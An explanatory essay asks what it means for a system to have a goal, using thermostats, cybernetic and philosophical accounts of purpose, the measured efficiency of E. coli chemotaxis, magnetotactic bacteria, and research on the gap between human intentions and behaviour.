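The same calculation applies if a faulty sensor reads 3 °C too high. The reading rises by only 0.6 °C, while the actual air temperature falls by 2.4 °C, even right beside the sensor. The thermostat keeps its reading nearly steady by letting the air cool, so its goal is like the one that Eby suspected Kennaway would ascribe to the robot. A candle near the sensor would raise the reading with much less energy than heating a whole room, but the thermostat can't light one, just as the robot can't shoot its own camera without a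 mirror.

Powers's test can tell two candidate goals apart only if some disturbance affects them differently, so it narrows down the possible goals but doesn't always leave just one.

Perceptual control theory makes far bigger claims about people and animals. Powers (1978) described two extremes in psychology. B. F. Skinner, at one extreme, thought that outside forces acting on a mechanism merely make it seem alive. Abraham Maslow, at the other, thought that people who have satisfied their basic needs have higher motivations. Powers placed his own work between them, among attempts to deal with inner purposes.

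In the theory, as Kennaway described it, a person is a hierarchy of control systems, fewer than a dozen levels deep. The higher systems set the targets of the lower ones, and the lowest move the muscles. He argued that an experimenter can disturb what an animal perceives but cannot set it. Someone who treats the disturbance as a stimulus and the animal's action as a response makes the same mistake as the visitor who thinks candles chill rooms. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, similarly argues that the usual analysis of behaviour as an effect of earlier causes doesn't apply to systems with negative feedback.

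These claims are controversial. Alexander complained that all the examples he had found involved simple movements, and he distrusted the claim by the theory's supporters that statistical tests are useless for studying living control systems. Another commenter called the theory pseudoscience after examining an experiment that Eby had chosen to support it. Eby agreed about that paper but still thought the theory had some merit.

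Nobody doubts that a thermostat contains a feedback loop, and Alexander accepted that it was a control system. He even said that if Kennaway's definition of a goal was as broad as it seemed, the blue-minimising robot had goals too. He would then deny only that the robot's goals were reflective and stayed the same in every context.

### Control as a reason to ascribe a goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* gives the classic argument that feedback is enough to justify describing a system as having a purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

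Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by its outward features. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if it doesn't, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour may be guided by feedback as it happens, and that feedback may or may not involve prediction. Their paper doesn't mention thermostats, but a heating system fits this scheme as active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, without prediction. It responds to the present temperature, much as an amoeba follows a source without anticipating where the source will go. A system that predicted a cold night and turned on early would be more like a cat that runs to where the mouse will be.

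The thermostat without its heater does not even seem to count as active, because the energy it controls is outside it. This agrees with what Kennaway said about the workbench.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make the word "teleology", which traditionally means explaining things by their purposes, respectable again. They thought it had been discredited mainly because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect, as if a room being warm this evening could turn on the heater this afternoon. They used the word only for purposes controlled by negative feedback. In a heating system, the difference between the current temperature and the set temperature turns on the heater, so no future event has to cause it.

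The room that settles at 16 °C never reaches 20 °C, so a room at 20 °C can't be what causes the thermostat to act. The paper's phrase "signals from the goal" is therefore misleading. It fits a torpedo, which can receive signals from a ship, but a thermostat can't receive signals from a 20 °C room that doesn't exist. The thermostat needs only a reading of the present temperature and a set point to compare it with.

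The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a very similar thesis in 1917, before the paper, and used the thermostat as one of his examples. But Wiener's growing reputation attracted critics.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the definitions given by Rosenblueth and colleagues. They had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a static object then "behaves" whenever other things move around it. They had also described a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a "correlation" with another object. Taylor noted that they never defined "correlation", and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation. On that reading, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a wall has reached such a condition.

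Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This is a more serious objection for the thermostat, because we may say that it aims at 20 °C only because we know what people want from their heating. But a visitor who didn't know what temperatures people find comfortable could vary the weather, record the heat, and find that the heater raises the temperature whenever the sensor is below 20 °C and stops when the sensor reaches it. Human purposes explain why someone built the system and chose that setting, but the visitor wouldn't need to know them to identify the goal.

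Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, they remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They gave the example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, of a car chasing a man to run him down. Either a human driver or a mechanism could be steering it. They thought that if the car behaves the same way in both cases, we should analyse its behaviour in the same way.

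This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine cannot have a purpose, but a weaker answer to Taylor. He went on to say that purposeful behaviour requires a desire, which need not be felt, and a belief, which may be tacit, that the behaviour will help to satisfy it. On his view, the car's movements are only evidence of what the driver wants, and they can mislead us, because the driver might be trying to return the man's wallet.

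On Taylor's view, a thermostat has a purpose only if it has something like beliefs and desires. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to say that it has them.

### Usefulness as a reason to ascribe a goal

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He gave his thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

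He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs or a goal to it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he pointed out that thermostats measure and represent temperature in many different ways, while their beliefs and goal stay much the same. A hotel guest who turns up an unfamiliar dial to 23 °C in a cold room expects the room to get warmer, even without knowing whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or a microchip.

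Ascribing beliefs and a goal to a thermostat also leaves some things out. At exactly 20 °C, McCarthy's thermostat believes that the room is OK, and the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21 °C. Someone can tell which by knowing how the switch works and how the room's temperature has changed, but not by knowing only the thermostat's present belief and its goal.

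McCarthy found a more useful example in his own house, where separate thermostats controlled the flow of hot water upstairs and downstairs, and a furnace thermostat kept the central supply hot. One day it was too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the flow but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each explanation gives a plumber a different place to look. Describing the system this way also lets us say that it had a goal but did nothing effective to achieve it.

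The family worked around the fault by turning off the whole system until the house had cooled. McCarthy noted that the heating system could physically have done this itself but lacked the knowledge. A more advanced system would have known whether its actions had succeeded and adapted when they failed.

McCarthy's reason for ascribing mental qualities can apply where Kennaway's reason for ascribing goals does not. Suppose someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. The thermostat no longer controls anything, so by Kennaway's standard of control it seems to have lost its goal. McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps us repair it. He justified this by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. Kennaway's remark about the table with a broken leg is similar. In both cases we have to know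 what the thing was like when it worked.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised the appeal to usefulness in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from its physical state and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will work as designed, for example that a thermostat's switch will close at 19 °C. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

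Dennett applied this cautiously to thermostats. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so very little about it makes its states concern temperature. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat more ways to detect and affect the temperature. As its connections with the world multiplied, its inner workings would suit fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about the warmth of a room. He thought there was no precise moment when it would begin to have real beliefs.

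The room that settles at 16 °C is an awkward case for the intentional stance, because a rational agent that had the same heater and wanted the room at 20 °C would heat it to 20 °C. The stance correctly predicts that the heater will give more heat in colder weather, but its prediction of the final temperature is 4 °C too high.

Another philosopher, John Searle, thought this approach was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Science* in which he calls McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration on behalf of the digital computer. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage. He had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy had listed the three.

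Searle argued in an earlier paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He concluded that we should reject any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats, because it fails to explain what makes minds different.

In his paper, McCarthy didn't claim that a thermostat understands what "too cold" means, because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. In a 1983 draft, he also rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has a mind, preferring to consider each mental quality separately. He argued that if we define a mind by most of the qualities of human minds, present machines don't have one, and we can't use our ordinary psychology to help us understand them.

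But by McCarthy's own standard, it isn't clear that we should ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. When we say that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect she might put on a jumper, close the window or ask who opened it. We expect none of this from the thermostat, so the same words give us much less information about it. Searle may well be right about belief, but a goal, understood as a state toward which a system's behaviour is directed, doesn't obviously require beliefs. One can therefore agree with him and still think that the thermostat has a goal because of what it controls.

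### Does the goal belong only to the person who sets the dial?

Even if a heating system's behaviour is directed toward a temperature, a person chose that temperature. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argued that we call a machine goal-seeking only by analogy, because its designer uses it to pursue a goal. The designer and the machine work toward the same end, but only the designer intends it. Similarly, we could say that only the person who sets a thermostat intends the room to reach the chosen temperature.

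The trouble with this view is that the person and the system may be working toward different temperatures. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the householder wants the room at 20 °C. Knowing how her heating works, she sets the dial to 25 °C. The room settles at 20 °C, where the heater supplies 2,000 watts (400 × 5) and the room loses 2,000 watts (100 × 20). She has the temperature she wants, but the system is 5 °C short of its set point. If it then warms up to 10 °C outside, the room rises to 22 °C, and the heater is still giving 1,200 watts. Her goal can't explain why the heater is on when the room is already too warm for her, so we have to mention the 25 °C set point. If a cat had knocked the dial to 25 °C, the heater would behave in the same way, even though nobody had chosen that temperature.

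The thermostat doesn't intend to reach 25 °C or care whether it does, so the commenter could accept all this and still say that 25 °C is just a setting. Anyone who uses "goal" only for what someone intends should say that the thermostat has none. Alexander's definition would also exclude it, since a thermostat does nothing to stop people from turning its dial. But an outside target alone isn't enough to exclude it. An employee may have the goal of finishing a report by Friday only because her manager chose the day.

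The same commenter called the robot's ineffectiveness a side issue. Better algorithms might make it more effective, but there was no evidence that they would give it intentions like its designer's. This seems right for the thermostat too. With the dial back at 20 °C, replacing the heater that gives 400 watts per degree with the one that gives 1,900 would warm the room from 16 to 19 °C on a freezing day, but someone who thought the goal belonged only to the householder would still have no reason to change their mind.

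## How does a bacterium seek food, and how well does it do it?

Nobody built *Escherichia coli* or set a dial for it, so any goal it has can't belong only to a designer or a householder. It also moves very wastefully. A cell near food spends almost as much time swimming away from the food as toward it, and someone who watched it for half a minute would struggle to guess where it was heading. Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals, and an attractant is a chemical that cells tend to move toward. Biologists understand chemotaxis in *E. coli* well enough to measure how wasteful it is.

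### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about 2 micrometres (µm) long, or two thousandths of a millimetre. It has about six thin filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles and ends up facing a new direction.

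The physicist Howard Berg used a microscope that automatically followed a single swimming cell, and published the results with D. A. Brown in 1972. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce some of their pages. One track shows an ordinary cell in a liquid where no direction was better than any other. It made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, about one every 1.1 seconds, at a mean speed of 21.2 µm/s. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. A run was equally likely to end at any moment, however long it had already lasted.

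A tumble changes the cell's direction without aiming it at anything. Berg and Brown measured 1,166 changes of direction and found that small turns were more common than large ones. The average turn after the shortest tumbles was 62°, compared with 90° for a completely random new direction. Runs aren't quite straight, because water molecules jostle the cell. Berg and Brown calculated that a sphere 2 µm across in the thickened liquid they used would typically turn 29° in one second and 58° in four. So even a cell that happened to point straight at its food would soon be off course.

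They also tracked a mutant incapable of chemotaxis. It swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run at 31.3 µm/s, almost 50% faster than the ordinary cell. Swimming speed is therefore a poor measure of how well a cell seeks food.

The ordinary cell can't steer, but it can change how long its runs last. BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium* quotes Berg and Brown's remark that differences in behaviour, whether genetic or environmental, lie chiefly in the lengths of runs. ("Twiddle" was their word for a tumble.)

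### Comparing the present with the recent past

To tell whether conditions are improving, and so when to extend a run, the cell compares concentrations at different times as it swims. It is too small to rely on comparing its front with its back. If the concentration of an attractant rises by 20% per millimetre, the concentrations at the cell's two ends differ by about 0.04%, but a run of 20 µm takes the cell through a change of 0.4%. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that random turning randomises the cell's orientation before it could reliably measure the difference across its own length.

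The comparison begins at receptors in the cell's membrane. They control CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins). One of these proteins, CheY, makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise when it carries phosphate, which makes the cell tumble. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the next tumble tends to come later.

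Without adaptation, a cell in rich surroundings would rarely tumble, and further improvements would make little difference to it. To adapt, the cell uses one enzyme that keeps adding small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another that removes them. The second enzyme works more slowly when CheA is less active, so the tags build up and raise CheA's activity again. The cell eventually returns to its usual tumbling rate, even though the concentration is still high. The number of tags reflects the concentration in the recent past, while the attractant bound to the receptors reflects the present concentration.

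Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, held hundreds of cells still and raised or lowered the attractant around them by 10%. Kinase activity, measured by a fluorescent signal, fell quickly after each increase and recovered over about 10 seconds. Like Kennaway's thermostat on the workbench, these cells responded to changes that their behaviour could no longer affect. In open water, a cell's swimming changes the concentration it senses, which in turn affects how it swims.

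Unlike a thermostat, though, the cell has no fixed set point for concentration, because it compares the current concentration with a recent one. It does return the activity of its kinase to a steady value. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* said that, according to perceptual control theory, the goal of *E. coli* is to keep its perceptions within certain ranges. That may describe adaptation, but it doesn't explain the swimming, because the cells that were held still restored their kinase activity without swimming, and a cell that climbs a gradient keeps disturbing that activity.

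### A drift of 2.6 µm per second

A simplified, invented example shows how slightly longer runs add up. Suppose a cell can only move up or down a gradient, at 20 µm/s. Its runs last 1.2 seconds on the way up and 0.9 seconds on the way down, and each tumble lasts 0.1 seconds. Up and down are equally likely after a tumble, so on average there is one run down for every run up. In such a pair, the cell swims 24 µm up and 18 µm down, which takes 2.3 seconds with the two tumbles. Its average drift is

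$$\frac{24 - 18}{1.2 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1} = \frac{6}{2.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ µm/s}$$

This is 13% of its swimming speed. To climb a millimetre, the cell swims 7 mm and takes more than six minutes, though it could have swum the millimetre directly in 50 seconds. If the runs were equally long in both directions, it would swim just as far and on average make no progress.

Compared with a cell that knows where the food is and swims straight there, a real bacterium is only 13% efficient. This standard of efficiency is the most demanding of the three, and no real cell could meet it, because jostling would turn it off course. A fairer comparison has to allow for how much the cell can find out.

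### The physical limit

Concentration is an average, but molecules reach a cell one at a time, at irregular intervals. In 1977, Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure concentration if it counted these molecules perfectly. *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?* (2015) compares this with human vision in near darkness, when the eye's receptors count single particles of light.

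Let a be the radius of the cell, c the concentration, D the rate at which the molecules diffuse, and T the time spent counting. Leaving out constant factors, the typical error in the measured concentration is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{aDT}}$$

A cell that swims up a gradient of steepness g at speed v goes through a change in concentration of vgT. If this change has to be larger than the error, the run must last at least

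$$T = \left(\frac{c}{aDv^2g^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

A cell of radius 1 µm might swim at 20 µm/s through a typical small nutrient, whose diffusion coefficient D is about 800 µm²/s. At a concentration of one micromolar, each cubic micrometre contains about 600 molecules. If the concentration rises by 20% per millimetre, the gradient g is about 0.12 molecules per cubic micrometre for every micrometre swum. The shortest useful run is then roughly half a second, so real runs, which last about a second, are long enough.

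*Sense and sensitivity* (2015), which gives the same formula, overstates the case in concluding that chemotaxis would be physically impossible with any shorter runs. Even when the change is smaller than the error, a measurement makes one direction slightly more likely than the other, and a cell can make progress by acting on many such measurements.

Berg and Purcell concluded that the machinery of bacterial chemotaxis was nearly optimal, but their calculation showed only that a cell could make the measurement. Experiments were needed to find out whether *E. coli* comes close to the limit.

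### Using information well and gathering little

Mattingly and colleagues measured, in bits, how much information reaches the kinase. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the cell is swimming up or down the gradient. To determine this before each tumble, the cell would need about one bit per second. In gradients where the concentration changes over millimetres to centimetres, the kinase gets about a hundredth of a bit per second.

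Very little information is enough to make some progress. They proved that in a shallow gradient the drift speed v<sub>d</sub> can't be greater than

$$v_d = v_0 F\sqrt{\frac{I \ln 2}{12 D_r}}$$

where v<sub>0</sub> is the swimming speed, I the information in bits per second, and D<sub>r</sub> the rate at which jostling turns the cell. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and for a typical cell it was 0.53. With a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell could climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

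They then recorded cells swimming in real gradients, for more than 100,000 seconds in total at each steepness. In a gradient of 20% per millimetre, their results imply that the kinase receives about 0.009 bits of information per second and that the cell drifts upward at 0.86 µm/s. With that information, the cell could drift upward at about 1.3 µm/s at most. Across the gradients they tested, the cells climbed at 66% (±5 percentage points) of the greatest speed that their information allowed.

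So *E. coli* uses its information well, but it might still be gathering only a small part of what is available, as this example shows. A blindfolded walker is trying to go north, and before every step someone spins him round to face either north or south. A friend mumbles which way he is facing, but the walker hears so badly that he gets it right only 56 times in 100, which gives him about a hundredth of a bit of information each time. His best policy is to trust what he hears, stepping forward if he hears "north" and backward if he hears "south". In 100 steps he takes 56 north and 44 south, a net gain of 12 steps north.

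He makes the best possible use of what he hears, but he hears only about 1% of the information in his friend's words. If he heard ten times as much, he would be right about 68 times in 100 and gain 36 steps. If he heard everything, he would gain all 100. His progress, like the cell's maximum speed, grows roughly with the square root of the information he receives, so with 1% of the information he makes about an eighth of the possible progress.

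*E. coli* has the same weakness as the walker. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, worked out how much a cell could learn about its changing surroundings from a perfect record of the molecules that arrive. They estimated that about 120,000 molecules of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*, reach the cell's sensor each second at a concentration of one micromolar. They then measured the response and the noise of the kinase in single cells. In very shallow gradients, the kinase captured at most about 1.4% of the available information. In the steepest gradient they considered, where the concentration rises by 40% per millimetre, it captured up to 10%. The share is higher there because a steeper gradient is easier to detect even with a poor sensor, not because the cells count molecules any better.

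Most of the loss happens inside the cell. The kinase's activity fluctuates over about nine seconds, even when the concentration is constant, and these fluctuations are much larger than the noise from the irregular arrival of molecules.

| Compared with | What is compared | Result for *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| A cell that swims straight to the food | Drift speed, in the invented example | 13% |
| A cell that detects every molecule that arrives | Information gathered | About 1%, or up to 10% in steeper gradients |
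| A cell that makes the best use of what its kinase receives | Drift speed | 66% |

Each result uses a different standard, so they don't contradict each other. None shows whether *E. coli* makes the best use of its abilities, because we don't know how well a cell with its equipment could sense. Mattingly and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the shortfall. A sensor that has to work across a wide range of concentrations may be less sensitive at any one of them. Better sensing may use more energy than it is worth, or the cell may have other tasks, such as staying where the concentration is highest. The researchers suggest measuring individual cells and mutants. If some come closer to the physical limit, the equipment itself can't be what holds the others back.

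### Does the lost information matter?

The work on molecule arrivals came out in *Nature Physics* in 2026, and Endres wrote a commentary on it for the same journal. He reports that in the team's simulations, an ideal cell that could use all the information in the arriving molecules drifted only a few times faster than a real one, rather than a hundred times faster. This is roughly what one would expect from the square root in the formula.

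Endres found the study compelling but doubted that cells need the information they lose. He cited Celani and Vergassola, who had argued that the cell's response maximizes its minimum uptake of attractant across all concentration patterns. This is a worst-case standard, like the one Papadimitriou and Yannakakis applied to searchers without a map. A cell could do very well by this standard and still climb a steady gradient more slowly than one specialized for such gradients. Endres also mentioned that noise can occasionally produce very long runs, which may help a cell explore when food is patchy.

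He also cited Brumley and colleagues, whose model of drift, fitted to experimental data, gave results that varied by only a few per cent across widely different levels of noise. They estimated that the precision of a marine bacterium was within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues disputed that figure because the calculation assumed that the cell starts a fresh measurement every 0.1 seconds, when it could average over about 0.45 seconds. The best possible precision depends on the cube of this time, so they concluded that the bacterium is about 90 times further from the limit.

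A more recent paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), describes conditions in which noise in the cell's input doesn't affect its drift, so a cell that gathered more information would climb no faster. The paper proposes reinterpreting low information efficiency in light of this. Endres thought detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry were needed to test how robust chemotaxis is, so it is still uncertain how much a real cell loses by sensing poorly.

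Whether *E. coli* has a goal hardly depends on which side is right. Anyone who doubts that a real bacterium has goals should also doubt that an ideal one does, as with the excellent thermostat.

### Attractants that the cell can't eat

All these measurements treat moving up a gradient of attractant as the cell's goal. A cell can do this without getting food, even though getting food seems the natural reason for doing it.

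In 1969 Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria*, an article on whether bacteria detect attractants themselves or the energy they get from them. In his experiments, Adler pushed a fine glass tube of attractant into a liquid full of bacteria. After an hour he rinsed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and the next day counted the colonies that had grown from the cells inside.

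Adler tested two kinds of mutant that couldn't metabolise the sugar galactose. One had a fault in each of the genes for three necessary enzymes, and the other lacked those genes. Both were strongly attracted to galactose. Ordinary cells, however, were not attracted to glycerol, though they could live on it. They were strongly attracted to the amino acid serine but not to pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use for energy. Adler concluded that being food is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chemical to attract the cells.

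In earlier work, Armstrong, Adler and Dahl isolated 40 mutant bacteria that could swim but were incapable of chemotaxis. The one they studied most closely consumed serine effectively but didn't move toward it.

The attractant in the 2021 experiments was α-methylaspartate, a modified amino acid that *E. coli* can hardly use for energy. The cells swam toward it at 66% of the best speed that their information allowed. They were therefore quite efficient at reaching the attractant, even though reaching it gave them almost no nourishment.

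### Bacteria with a compass

Other bacteria, called magnetotactic, contain chains of magnetic crystals that align the cell with the earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. Frankel explains in *Magnetite and Magnetotaxis in Bacteria and Algae* that by following the field they find their preferred habitat and avoid the toxic effects of oxygen. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, the field slopes steeply downward toward the north. *Migration rate of mud bacteria as a function of magnetic field strength* describes how bacteria separated from the mud at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, swim north along the field and quickly return to the bottom, where they seem to do best.

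A magnet can mislead magnetic bacteria. Exploratorium's *Magnetic Bacteria* shows that when an observer turns a magnet, the bacteria swim in the new direction. If the field above the mud were reversed, the bacteria that normally swim down would swim up, toward water with more oxygen, and those that followed the field best would come to harm soonest.

The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986 while trying to explain how anything can misrepresent the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much petrol is in the tank, so a stuck gauge can be wrong. On such theories, the functions of an organism's parts usually depend on what natural selection or learning favoured them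 for.

The function of the bacterium's compass is not obvious. In the reversed field, the compass is wrong if its function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but if its function is only to indicate the direction of the field, it is working perfectly and the bacterium is just in an unfortunate place. Dretske saw that natural selection alone doesn't determine which function it has, because the compass helped the bacterium's ancestors by doing both. He thought that a definite error was possible only in a creature that had more than one way of detecting the same thing and could learn new ones.

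The philosopher Ruth Millikan was more willing to choose. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, she held that the magnetic crystals direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not toward the north. Her answer explains why the crystals were worth having, but it leaves open what the individual bacterium's behaviour is directed toward.

Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that in the laboratory these bacteria swim north in response to high levels of oxygen. If so, changing the oxygen while leaving the magnetic field alone could help test whether north is their goal. A bacterium that simply aimed at north would swim the same way at any oxygen level, so a change in its behaviour would count against that goal. But in a reversed field, high oxygen would keep driving the bacterium upward into more oxygen, and nothing in this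 response would turn it round.

The same report describes an exception, a New England bacterium that swims south when oxygen is high. If the compass only helped bacteria by leading them down to the mud, this one should have been at a serious disadvantage, so the usual explanation may be incomplete.

### Attractant, nutrition or survival?

At least three goals are plausible for *E. coli*. For each, the table compares what the cell does with what a well-informed cell pursuing that goal would do.

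| Chemical nearby | What *E. coli* does | Goal: more attractant | Goal: nutrition | Goal: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serine, which it can eat | Moves toward it | Move toward it | Move toward it | Move toward it |
| Galactose, if the cell can't metabolise it | Moves toward it | Move toward it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Glycerol, which it can eat | Ignores it | Ignore it | Move toward it | Move toward it if food is short |
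| A harmful alcohol | Moves away from it | Ignore it | Ignore it | Move away from it |

*An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, from the University of Utah, is the source for the last row: *E. coli* swims away from potentially harmful chemicals such as alcohols and fatty acids. So finding more attractant can't be the cell's only goal, but it explains the first three rows better than the alternatives do.

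We can identify attractants by the receptors that detect them, so the cell can fail to move toward them. If "attractant" just meant whatever the cell moves toward, it could not fail, and its goal would be as empty as the robot's supposed goal of firing whenever it sees blue. The cell can go down the gradient for several runs in a row, or climb at a fraction of the speed that its information allows. It also reaches the attractant by a different route each time, and after a tumble sends it the wrong way, it tends to tumble again sooner than it would have on the way up.

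One could still insist that the goal is nutrition and that the cell pursues it badly. Inefficiency alone can't rule this out. Nutrition also has something in its favour, since it helps to explain why *E. coli* has receptors for sugars and amino acids at all. But Adler's mutants entered the tube of galactose even though they got nothing from it, which suggests that the attraction doesn't depend on being fed. Nutrition seems to stand to the cell's behaviour much as a comfortable bedroom stands to a thermostat in the hall. It is the reason for having the system, but the system responds to something else. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the householder has intentions and natural selection has none.)

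Survival is a broader candidate for the cell's goal. It covers both seeking food and avoiding poison, but it is too broad to predict much about how a cell will respond to a particular chemical. It would lead us to expect a hungry cell to seek out glycerol. Some philosophers think an organism's goals come from the way it maintains itself. If so, survival might matter even if no single movement is directed toward it.

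In ordinary conditions, the three goals often lead to the same behaviour. The University of Utah describes colonies in a soft gel that contains both serine and aspartate. The cells eat the serine first, which leaves less of it where they are than further out, and they reach fresh food by moving up this gradient. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the gradients around migrating groups of cells can be steeper than any they tested, which may be why a poor sensor is good enough. Climbing the gradient is a good way for a cell in such a colony to get fed, but not for a cell moving toward α-methylaspartate, although both cells are doing the same thing.

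## Do people pursue their own goals efficiently?

Human goals are far more varied than those of *E. coli*, and nobody has a comparable measure of how efficiently people pursue them. But people often neglect easy ways of getting what they say they want. Eby made a similar point when he remarked that people could meet many of their goals more easily by doing the equivalent of the robot shooting its own camera.

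### Eight things a strategic person would do

*Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010) begins with another LessWrong user's example of a man whose only goal is to be the best comedian ever. To improve, he watches old episodes of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*.

Salamon compares the aspiring comedian to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so we don't need a hidden fear of success to explain the failure. Most ways of trying to become a comedian also fail. She guesses that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough toward the few that work.

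She lists eight things that people don't do automatically. A strategic person would:

1. Ask what she is trying to achieve.
2. Ask how she could tell whether she had achieved it, and how to track her progress.
3. Become strongly curious about anything that would help.
4. Gather that information, for example by asking how others have achieved the same goal.
5. Test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track of which work.
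6. Put most of her remaining effort into the methods that work best.
7. Make sure that she really wants the goal, and settle her doubts in advance.
8. Use her surroundings and the people around her to keep up her motivation.

Salamon gives everyday examples of people who omit these steps. People take long training courses "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. They type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor. They spend their Saturdays trying to enjoy themselves without tracking which activities they actually enjoy. People who are good with numbers fear illness and car accidents, and take precautions, but don't look up the risks.

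She grants that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that fit the role, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. The comedian may do all of this. But she leaves open whether her eight steps only help people achieve goals or "would be part of what it means to 'have goals' at all".

The steps seem to be helpful for pursuing a goal but not necessary for having one. A thirsty man who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water plainly wants a drink, though he hasn't tested several methods or asked how he will know when he has drunk it. On this view, the two-finger typist wants to type faster but goes about it badly. If the steps were necessary, most people would have very few goals, and Alexander's conclusion about his robot would apply much more widely. The steps matter more for long projects whose best means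 are not obvious.

Salamon thinks people reason better than they motivate themselves. She knows that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and that ice cream is unhealthy, but knowing this doesn't automatically change what frightens or attracts her. Alexander's robot has a similar problem when he gives it an intelligent module that can't control the laser. Unlike the robot, people can override their impulses with some effort, and can gradually train them.

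Her essay offers examples and a plausible explanation, but no measurements. Psychologists have measured how often people do what they intend to do, which is a narrower question.

### From intention to action

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. They cite an analysis of 422 studies that found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did, so differences in intention account for about 28% (0.53²) of the variation in behaviour. The mismatch comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't ("inclined abstainers"), and much less from people who act without intending to.

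A correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened an intention or a comparison group, then measured both groups' behaviour. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 within-group standard deviations, but behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only 64%.

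Even the smaller figure may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. According to Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (d = 0.07). Behaviour still changed by d = 0.20, so some of the 0.36 probably came from something else, such as greater confidence. But the treatments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most (a correlation of 0.57), as we would expect if intentions do have an effect.

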